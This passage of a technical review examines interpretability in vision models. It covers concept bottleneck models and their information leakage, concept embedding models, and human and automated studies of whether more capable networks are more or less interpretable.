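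For the X-rays, the last step, f, was a small network with three layers. Replacing it with a single linear layer, which is easier to interpret, left the accuracy before correction about the same but made corrections less effective. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Renaming axes and discarding information

A rotation changes a layer's axes but keeps all its information. Concept whitening does almost the same. Its whitening and rotation steps are both reversible as long as no neuron is an exact linear combination of the others, and the layer keeps the same number of neurons. Later layers can therefore still use unnamed features, which is why accuracy barely changes and why a network can depend on an unnamed axis for the border of a lesion. A concept bottleneck is meant to discard everything except the listed concepts, so that a user can see all the evidence that the class prediction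 is supposed to depend on.

On CUB, the small number of neurons does not seem to explain the bottleneck's errors. The standard model had an error of 17.5% when it also had to pass everything through 112 neurons, against 17.3% without the narrow layer. The error rose only when those neurons had to match 112 particular attributes that crowdworkers had labelled. So 112 numbers were enough to identify the birds almost as well as the full network could, but they were not the labelled attributes.

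Rotating the axes alone couldn't have supplied those attributes either. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict them from a standard network trained without the concept labels. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. An axis of a rotated layer is a linear combination of the old neurons, just as a probe is, so no rotation of that layer could do better than the best linear probe. If a network hasn't already learned to represent a concept, alignment has to change the features as well as the axes, and accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

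A well-trained bottleneck does not necessarily keep its concepts separate either. Rudin and colleagues want all of a layer's information about a concept to pass through that concept's neuron, but they note that a neuron can predict its concept accurately without meeting this condition. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues had trained an ordinary network, without whitening, to classify concepts with individual neurons. The average cosine between images of different concepts was still about 0.74, the same as with no concept training. The neuron for "black plumage" in a bottleneck could therefore also carry information about red patches, a form of the leakage that makes it hard to tell where these models' accuracy comes from.

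Koh and colleagues suggest compensating for an incomplete list of concepts by adding a side channel from the image to the class. The model could then use the white edge on a tricoloured blackbird's shoulder even if nobody had listed it. But the side channel could also carry information about the red patch. If a user changed "red shoulder patch" from yes to no, the model might still predict "red-winged blackbird", because that information would reach the class through the side channel.

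## The view that capability and interpretability are unrelated

Researchers who build concept-aligned models change a network and measure the effect on its accuracy. Others have tested how well people understand the parts of existing networks. If making a network more interpretable lowers its accuracy, the most accurate networks might be the hardest to understand. If better networks instead learn features closer to the ones people use, their parts should be easier to understand. Some of these studies found little sign of either pattern, and their authors concluded that a model's capability, meaning its performance on useful tasks, is a poor guide to its interpretability.

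### Choosing between two photographs

Roland Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. (This is not the Zimmermann of DINO-QPM.) The smallest was GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network with 6.8 million weights, and one of the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

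Suppose a neuron responds to red shoulder patches. A participant sees the nine images that activate it most and the nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new photographs, perhaps a red-winged blackbird and a bowl of soup, should activate it more. The neuron's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, which would be about half if participants guessed.

The researchers drew 84 neurons at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each neuron. In some trials, the examples were synthetic images optimized to activate the neuron as strongly as possible.

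With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. These scores had no visible relationship with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, and adding weights or training images didn't raise them. With synthetic pictures, scores were lower for all the networks and seemed to fall as accuracy rose. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The paper's abstract describes this as a hint that modern models are "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", so its authors did not treat accuracy and interpretability as clearly unrelated.

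A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two photographs were the most extreme in the dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activity. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to 50%. People could often recognise what activated a neuron most, but they were much less able to tell how it would respond to other images.

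### Software in place of the participants

Testing people is expensive, so nine networks was close to the practical limit. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Roland Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained on human judgments to rate how similar two images look.

For each of the two new photographs, the method takes the average similarity to the high-activation examples and subtracts the average similarity to the low-activation ones. If the blackbird's averages are 0.6 and 0.3, its result is 0.3. If the soup's are 0.4 and 0.5, its result is −0.1. The bigger the gap between the two results, here 0.4, the higher the probability the method assigns to a correct choice. The neuron's score is the average probability over 20 such pairs.

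These scores matched the human ones closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single neurons. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data limits the single-neuron correlation to about 0.82. They also used the method to pick neurons that people should find especially easy or hard to interpret, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons, with a correlation of around −0.5. Within a single ResNet-50, the average interpretability score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple features such as colours and later replace them with more complicated ones that people find harder to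 recognise.

This is the best evidence against the view that capability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlation of −0.5 is moderate, accounting for only a quarter of the variation between networks, and the network averages all fell between about 0.80 and 0.91. Many of the 835 networks are also close relatives, so they provide less evidence than 835 independent networks would. Still, a pattern across hundreds of networks is stronger evidence than the lack of a pattern across nine.

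*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also used an automated comparison, and found that vision transformers usually score lower on interpretability, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Its interpretability measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. If its ranking is right, accuracy and interpretability may rise together within one family of networks even if the most accurate family is less interpretable than another.

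### Getting the answer by elimination

A participant choosing between two photographs may not need to know what the neuron responds to. If the low-activation examples are full of soup, the participant can simply reject the photograph of soup. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a May 2026 preprint, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested how much this matters.

They replaced the nine high-activation examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what activates the neuron, so participants should have been right about 50% of the time. Participants were instead right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Both results were significantly above chance, and the shortcut helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

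In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The ranking reversed when Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's new baseline, which left ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 27.

However, the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline from each score. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. A common way to correct for guessing is to divide the gain by the points available. This gives 23/40 ≈ 58% for ResNet-50 and, using the rounded scores, 26.4/46.4 ≈ 57% for ViT-B/32, so the two networks are roughly tied. The control experiment is good evidence that small differences on this task are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the transformer is easier to understand.

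The automated scores may have the same problem, because the software also compares each photograph with the low-activation examples. Its close agreement with human participants doesn't rule this out, since they could use the shortcut too. Elimination could explain part of the pattern across 835 networks, but nobody has shown that it does.

Testing single neurons can also mislead. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), 481 participants judged both neurons and features that an algorithm had extracted from combinations of neurons. The extracted features were consistently easier to understand. ResNet50 was more interpretable than an older network, VGG16, but only when participants judged the extracted features. ResNet50's features were less aligned with its neurons than VGG16's were, so testing neurons put ResNet50 at a disadvantage.

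How serious this is depends on whether people want single neurons to stand for concepts. If they do, a network with polysemantic neurons is less interpretable even when a second algorithm can separate the concepts those neurons mix, but neuron scores measure the wrong thing for anyone willing to use that algorithm.

### Clicking and describing

To compare models more fairly, Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that have no second photograph to eliminate. They tested sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For each model, they trained an autoencoder to rebuild the model's vector for each small square of an image. In most of the models, this vector has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder rebuilt it using at most 38 features from a dictionary of 7,680.

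They chose 559 ImageNet photographs from a wide range of categories. For each photograph and model, they picked the three features that contributed most to a linear probe's answer, leaving out any feature that was active on more than 10% of the image squares. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering about 500 to 1,300 different features. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active.

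The clicking task measures what the paper calls localizability. Participants see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be active. The score depends on the new photograph's heatmap, which the participants don't see. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the share with a value lower than the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

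s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to red shoulder patches, and in its heatmap for a photograph of a blackbird, the average value is higher than 70% of the pixel values. A click near the edge of the patch, on a pixel that has a higher value than 91% of the others, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A click on the reeds, on a pixel that has a higher value than 35% of the others, scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25.

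Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but strictly it is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activity. Clicks spread at random over the photograph would average 0.75 − 0.5 × p_μ, which is 0.40 here and 0.50 for a feature whose average lies exactly in the middle. Random guessing therefore doesn't score the same for every feature. People also don't click at random. Someone who always clicked on the main object might do well without understanding the feature, and the paper doesn't report a version of its control experiment for this task.

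The describing task measures what the paper calls semanticity. Participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A version of CLIP is then used to measure plausibility, which is how well the description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. The researchers also measure agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. If one person writes "red shoulder" and another "scarlet patch on wing", agreement should be high.

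### Six vision transformers

The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who had passed attention checks. Two of the six models were ordinary supervised transformers, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four were about the same size as ViT-B. The median scores were as follows, with localizability multiplied by 100:

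| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Unrelated descriptions would score 0.19 on plausibility, and SigLIP's margin above that level was about a quarter smaller than ViT-B's, even though the plausibility scores look close. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them.

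Colin and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their tools. ViT-B still scored higher than the foundation models on plausibility when they used six other programs for matching text with images. They also trained a second set of autoencoders and kept only the features that appeared in both sets, which changed localizability by at most 3.3 points.

Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, HSIC, changed part of the result. ViT-B remained first with 73.8, but DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, so ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell to 69.2, below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The ranking of DINOv2 and SigLIP below ViT-B seems reliable, but the size of ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP depends heavily on the heatmap method.

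*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) again found supervised transformers easier to understand than self-supervised and foundation models. This is not fully independent support, because three of the same researchers ran the study and again asked people to predict where autoencoder features would be active.

Another automated test of autoencoder features gave a different order. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), one program captioned 16 sections of each image, and a language model guessed from the captions what a feature represented. The language model then predicted the feature's activity in other images, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

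On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 scored 0.08, SigLIP 0.06 and a supervised transformer 0.05 with the same general type of autoencoder that Colin and colleagues used. With another type, they scored 0.43, 0.32 and 0.42 respectively. But on a separate measure, the similarity of a feature's most activating images, the supervised transformer ranked first in every comparison.

This is a reason to be cautious about any ranking based on autoencoders, but it is not strong evidence against the human results. Captions lose a lot of visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with human performance on only 14 images, finding a correlation of 0.62 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Colin and colleagues tested people directly and on far more features.

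### What six models can rule out

Having ranked the models, Colin and colleagues compared the rankings with performance on three tasks. The first was ImageNet classification. The second was segmentation, which means labelling every part of a picture. The third was perceptual grouping, which means working out which parts of a picture belong to the same object. The rank correlations were:

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
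|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these was statistically significant. The paper describes the relationship between interpretability and task performance as "neither a tradeoff nor a free lunch" and concludes that the two are largely independent.

This conclusion is too strong for six models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation for six models without ties is

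ρ = 1 − Σd²/35

Six models can be ranked in 720 orders. If performance and interpretability were unrelated, a rank correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction would occur in 24 of the 720, or 3.3%. A correlation of at least 0.829, the next possible value, would occur in 5.8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Only an almost perfect match or reversal between the rankings can therefore count as significant. If the true correlation across vision models were −0.6, a study of six models would detect it only about a fifth of the time.

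All six correlations between the interpretability measures and performance on classification and segmentation are negative, as a trade-off would predict. The weakest is −0.48, and a standard approximation gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or even a moderate positive one. The three interpretability measures also rank the models similarly, so the six correlations are not six separate pieces of evidence for a trade-off.

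The main finding also looks rather like a trade-off, because the foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ones but less interpretable. Colin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. If that were true, greater capability would have reduced interpretability, at least in these models.

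Differences among the foundation models support their view better. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate on ImageNet as CLIP, but both scored around 8 points lower on localizability, so accuracy clearly doesn't determine how interpretable a model is. There could still be a general tendency with exceptions, which the automated scores for 835 networks also suggest.

### Compact features and broad categories

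Colin and colleagues did find two properties that seemed to predict interpretability. One was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap with n pixel values x,

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

With four pixels, the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, the highest possible score. Four equal values give (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. Locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It makes sense that a feature active only on the bird's shoulder is easier for people to interpret than one active across the bird, the reeds and the water.

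The other property was similarity alignment at a coarse level. A model can agree with people that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass without matching their judgments of two similar butterflies. Agreement with human odd-one-out choices on THINGS correlated with the three interpretability measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On a second dataset of broad comparisons, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Interpretability was not clearly related to a model's agreement with people about fine visual differences, or to whether it looked at the same parts of an image as they do.

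These positive findings come from the same six models as the negative ones, so they need the same caution. The paper reports 33 correlations between interpretability and other properties of the models, including performance, and seven are significant by its own calculations. If the tests were independent and none of these properties were related to interpretability, one or two correlations would be significant by chance. Seven is more than that, but the tests overlap heavily, so they aren't independent.

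The paper's p-values also seem to come from an approximation that works poorly for so few models. By the exact threshold of 0.886, only the correlations of locality with localizability and plausibility are significant. No result for THINGS is significant. A standard correction for 33 tests would require a p-value below 0.0015, which no result from six models could reach, because even two identical rankings give a p-value of 2/720, or 0.0028.

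The autoencoders in the paper reconstructed some models' activations more accurately than others, capturing from 71% of the variation for ViT-S to 90% for SigLIP. The rank correlation between this figure and plausibility is −0.94, almost as strong as any result for locality. Colin and colleagues point out that poor reconstruction can't explain the foundation models' low scores, since the autoencoders for those models worked better. That is right, but the correlation also shows that a property can track interpretability closely across six models without being an obvious cause of it.

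Earlier evidence also weighs against a link between locality and interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 that, across 767 neurons, neither concentrated activity within an image nor responding to few images reliably predicted how well people understood a neuron. This doesn't directly contradict the later result, which compares averages for whole models rather than individual neurons. Their participants also chose between two photographs, which doesn't require knowing where a neuron is active. Still, if locality generally made features easier to understand, some sign of it might have appeared among the neurons.

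### Designing for interpretability

Colin and colleagues argue that interpretability has to be an explicit aim because better performance won't produce it. This part of their view has good support. Neither human study found that more capable models were easier to understand, and the automated study of 835 networks found that they tended to be less interpretable. The view is also compatible with a trade-off, since making a model more interpretable may still reduce its performance.

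Colin and colleagues cite DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, as an example of what design could achieve. It is one of the most capable of the six models and scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But CLIP scored 79.7 to DINOv3's 79.6 without that training, and it did better on plausibility. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are also different models, so the improvement may have other causes. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without encouraging local features, then measure both accuracy and human understanding. Colin and colleagues agree that only direct experiments can show whether such training reduces capability.

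Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that the field has put most of its effort into inventing explanation methods and little into checking whether models are becoming easier to understand. They want the tests to involve independent evaluators, on whom trust and certification depend, rather than experts who may only confirm what they already expect. None of the studies above has met this standard. A person who can click on a red shoulder patch understands one feature, but may still be unable to predict when the model will mistake a blackbird for a crow.

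## Whether the accuracy of concept models comes from their concepts

The accuracy of a concept bottleneck model should show how well its listed concepts predict the species, but leakage can raise that accuracy by letting a concept's predicted value carry extra information about the species. A bottleneck that leaks heavily is close to an ordinary network with some of its neurons named after concepts. If it matches an ordinary network's accuracy, that is poor evidence that a model can rely on concepts without losing accuracy.

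### How a shared concept can separate two species

In the example with four equally common species, red-winged and tricoloured blackbirds shared all three listed concepts, so a model that used only those concepts could not exceed 75% accuracy. Suppose a bottleneck gives "red shoulder patch" a probability of 0.9 for every red-winged blackbird and 0.6 for every tricoloured one. Both predictions are right, since both birds have the patch. But the class predictor can score "red-winged" as 10 times this probability and "tricoloured" as a constant 7.5. The "red-winged" score is then 9 for a red-winged blackbird, which is above 7.5, and 6 for a tricoloured one, which is below it. Accuracy can now reach 100%, although the concept does not distinguish the two species. A user who asks for an explanation sees only that the model detected a red shoulder patch, whichever of the two species is shown.

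Joint training encourages this, because pushing the two probabilities apart reduces the class error and barely increases the concept error. It can also happen by accident. For example, the white edge on a tricoloured blackbird's patch may make the patch look less typical and so lower the network's confidence, and the class predictor can learn to use the difference.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the condition for leakage as p(y|c) ≠ p(y|c, x), meaning that the image x contains information about the class y that the concepts c do not. Here, the three concepts leave a 50% chance that the bird is red-winged, while the photograph shows whether it is. Most real lists of concepts are incomplete in this way.

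### One neuron in place of ten concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by taking concepts away. They used the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study and trained bottlenecks with a single concept neuron, once for each of the ten concepts. One concept, such as bone spurs, should be a mediocre guide to the overall grade. For comparison, they gave a predictor the true value of the same concept. The root mean square errors were as follows:

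| Source of the grade | One concept at a time | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint bottleneck's accuracy depended little on its concepts. Using only the tenth concept, it had an error of 0.44, while a predictor given that concept's true value had an error of 0.80. Koh and colleagues' standard network, which had no concept labels, had an error of 0.441. The neuron named after that one concept therefore carried about as much information about the grade as an ordinary network gets from the whole X-ray.

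The sequential bottleneck, which learns the concepts before it is trained on any grades, behaved much more as intended. Its error fell to 0.42 only with all ten concepts, so its good result on the X-rays probably comes mostly from them. Margeloiu and colleagues describe its single-concept errors as similar to those from the true concept values, but the bottleneck's errors were lower for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. The difference may be due to mild leakage, or to finer information about the concept itself, because the concept labels are coarse grades and a network can predict a value between two of them.

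On CUB, the researchers measured how much each concept influenced each class and compared the results with those from a predictor that used the true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models.

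Saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are unsuited to this use. The finding is easy to believe for CUB, though, because Koh and colleagues' majority vote gives all birds of a species the same concept labels. A network can therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird. It would then be inferring the concept from the species, whereas the explanation implies that it infers the species from the concept.

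### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concepts first does not solve the problem, so joint training is not its only cause. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a classifier that used the true concepts could do no better than chance. The sequential bottleneck, which learns the concepts first, still classified 69% of the images correctly.

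The explanation is that the probability a network outputs for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it also reflects where the image lies along that axis. In this dataset, the output had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The network learned the concepts without the labels "odd" and "even", but its outputs contained enough information about the image for the next step to predict those labels.

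In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers. The task was to predict whether at least two were positive, but the model had concept labels for the signs of only two. When those two signs agree, which happens half of the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two signs alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, the same limit as for the blackbirds. (The paper's appendix puts the limit at about 83%, but a network trained on the two true signs got exactly 75%.) A joint bottleneck with only two neurons scored above 90% whenever the weight on the concept loss was 0.1 or less.

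Each neuron predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Checking the concepts would therefore not have revealed that each neuron also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

Mahinpei and colleagues also showed that the accuracy of a leaking model depends on details unrelated to the concepts. On another artificial dataset, the true concepts predicted the class with 74.5% accuracy, and the predicted concepts, which could take any numerical value, with 95.9%. When the researchers changed only the concept layer's output function, so that its values fell between 0 and 1, accuracy from the predicted concepts dropped to 89.5%. The concepts and the data were the same in both cases, so neither 95.9% nor 89.5% measures how informative the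 concepts are.

### Hard concepts, spare neurons and rejected images

The simplest remedy is to round each soft concept, which is a probability, to a hard concept, which is either 0 or 1. If the model rounds 0.9 and 0.6 to 1, the two blackbirds look identical again and the ceiling on accuracy returns to 75%.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) show how large the effect can be. They adapted the dataset of three hidden numbers so that the task was to predict whether the first two add up to more than zero. The concepts were again the signs of the numbers. The ceiling for a model that uses only the signs is again 75%, because they determine the answer only when they agree. A soft bottleneck scored 98.4%, while a hard one scored 77.8%, which is within sampling error of the ceiling for 600 test examples.

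On CUB, the hard bottleneck reached 67.1% accuracy and the soft one 73.0%, but leakage may not explain the whole gap. A probability of 0.6 can also reflect real uncertainty about a concept, for instance when the bird is in deep shade, and rounding it to 1 discards that uncertainty. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that the strictest version, hard concepts with independent training, loses accuracy because the two parts of the model cannot adapt to each other. The gap of about six points is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much leakage contributed to the soft model's accuracy.

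Hard concepts can leak information too, because a long row of zeros and ones can encode a lot about an image. Using 100 meaningless hard concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted with 78% accuracy whether a number was odd or even. A jointly trained model could also encode a bird's species in a false concept value, for example by marking every tricoloured blackbird as having a yellow head. This would lower the accuracy of the concepts, so someone could notice it.

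Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), observed that training the class predictor on concept probabilities improves its accuracy but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less effective. They kept the concepts hard and tried to recover the lost accuracy in other ways. One was to predict the concepts in sequence, each taking account of those before it. Suppose a bird is half hidden and has either a red shoulder patch or a yellow head, with equal probability. Independent predictions would give a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. If the model first predicts the red patch, it can then rule out the yellow head.

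They also added a side channel, so that extra information no longer has to be encoded in a concept. However, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that the side channel improves accuracy but makes the model less interpretable and corrections less useful.

Mahinpei and colleagues had already tried a simple version by adding a third, unlabelled neuron to the bottleneck that lacked its third concept. They report that this neuron did not align consistently with the missing concept, with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs. That may be too pessimistic, because an unlabelled neuron can track a concept in reverse, which makes an AUC near 0 as informative as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that the neuron often tracked the missing concept, but sometimes in reverse. The remedy still failed in its main purpose, because the two labelled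 neurons still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of almost 0.7.

Concept whitening did not stop leakage either. The researchers could predict any of three digit concepts from any of the whitened axes they tested. Later layers receive a whole activation map for each axis, which contains more information than the single number used to check the alignment. Removing the correlation between two quantities also doesn't necessarily make them independent. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines it.

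Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar images. Their model learns typical concept values for each class and learns to reconstruct the image from its internal values. It rejects an image if the concept values are far from those of every class or if the reconstruction is too inaccurate. They trained it only on images of the digits 4 and 5, then tested whether its two concepts could separate odd from even among the other digits. Their measure of leakage is 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Leakage was about 28% (64% accuracy) for an ordinary bottleneck and about 2% for the GlanceNet.

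The rejection step accounted for nearly all of this improvement. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images and made random predictions for those, and without that step leakage rose to about 30%. In a test with small artificial shapes, where the class depended on a position that had barely varied during training, an ordinary bottleneck leaked 80% and the GlanceNet almost nothing. Rejecting unusual images is sensible, but it does not make the concepts themselves less leaky. Both blackbirds appear in the training photographs, so a GlanceNet would be unlikely to reject either one, and the values 0.9 and 0.6 would still separate them.

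Hard concepts remain a common choice. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, use them to avoid leakage, but they point out that a neuron trained on the label "has stripes" may respond to the background instead. Rounding the concept's value cannot fix that mismatch. To address it, their model ties each concept to example image parts that a user can inspect, relabel or remove. They report about the same accuracy as other concept models.

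### Two vectors for every concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave each concept more room. Their concept embedding model computes two vectors for concept i from the image, ĉᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and ĉᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. It also predicts the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

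Suppose the vectors for "red shoulder patch" are (3, 1) and (−1, 0) and the probability is 0.9. The mixture is (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1, 0.9 × 1 + 0) = (2.6, 0.9). The model joins the mixtures for all the concepts into one list, and a linear layer computes the class from it. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers for each, the list for CUB has 1,792 numbers.

If a user knows that the patch is there, she sets the probability to 1 and the vector becomes (3, 1). To make such corrections effective, the researchers randomly replace each concept's prediction with the true label during training, with a probability of 0.25. When they do, the class error adjusts only the vector for the correct answer.

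They tested the model on CUB, on photographs of celebrities' faces from a dataset called CelebA, and on artificial data. The CelebA task had 256 classes, one for each combination of eight facial attributes, and the model had concept labels for only six of the eight. In the artificial dataset called Dot, the model had to say whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction. The accuracies were:

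| Model | CUB | CelebA | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concept labels | 73.4% | 26.8% | 97.6% |
| Hard bottleneck | 67.1% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Soft bottleneck | 73.0% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Soft bottleneck with unlabelled neurons | 70.7% | 30.2% | 96.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 77.1% | 30.6% | 97.1% |

The concept embedding model beat the network without concept labels on both sets of photographs. It also responded well to corrections, while the bottleneck with unlabelled neurons hardly responded. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first concept-based model that did not require a compromise between accuracy, interpretability and responsiveness to corrections, and they described it in the paper's subtitle as going "beyond" the trade-off.

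Much of the concept embedding model's accuracy on Dot cannot come from the concepts. The task is to predict whether the angle between two arrows is less than 90 degrees, and the two concepts record which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. The angle is below 90 degrees in three quarters of cases when the arrows are on the same side, and in one quarter when they are on opposite sides. A model given only the concepts could be right at most 75% of the time, so at least 22 points of the concept embedding model's 97.1% accuracy come from information that the concepts don't contain.

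The vectors carry the extra information. If the photograph of a tricoloured blackbird produced (3, −1) for "red shoulder patch" and that of a red-winged blackbird produced (3, 1), the class layer could tell the species apart by the second number. Rounding the probability wouldn't prevent this, because both birds have the patch and so both vectors would pass through unchanged. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information flows through concepts, since the concept labels supervise each whole vector. But this supervision only requires the vectors to encode whether the concept is present, and they can still encode the species as well.

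Their measure of interpretability has the same gap. The concept alignment score groups images with similar vectors for a concept and checks whether the images in each group have the same label for it. A vector that also encodes the species can score perfectly. On CUB, the concept embedding model scored 86.1 and the ordinary bottlenecks about 81, but the network trained without concept labels scored 82.1. The researchers suspect this is because many CUB concepts belong to only a few species. If so, the score on this dataset partly measures how well a model distinguishes species.

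Some of the evidence that supports the paper can also be read as evidence of leakage. The vectors for "has white wings" clustered by species within the "yes" and "no" groups. When the researchers simulated a user who made a few wrong corrections, accuracy fell less than in ordinary bottlenecks. They suggest this is because the vector for the wrong answer still carries useful information about the class. The model tolerates these mistakes only because its class prediction does not depend entirely on what the user says about the concept.

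### Measuring how much a model uses its side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that concept embedding models and several related designs are versions of one general model. One part predicts the concepts c from the image x, another predicts the contents of a side channel z, and a third predicts the class y from both:

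p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c, z)

The sum runs over all possible values of c and z. In a concept embedding model, z consists of the pairs of vectors. In the Deep Concept Reasoner, z is a logical rule that a network generates for each image and the model then applies to the concepts. For a tricoloured blackbird, the rule could be "tricoloured if black", or even "always tricoloured". Anyone can read such a rule, but the network that generates it makes the real decision.

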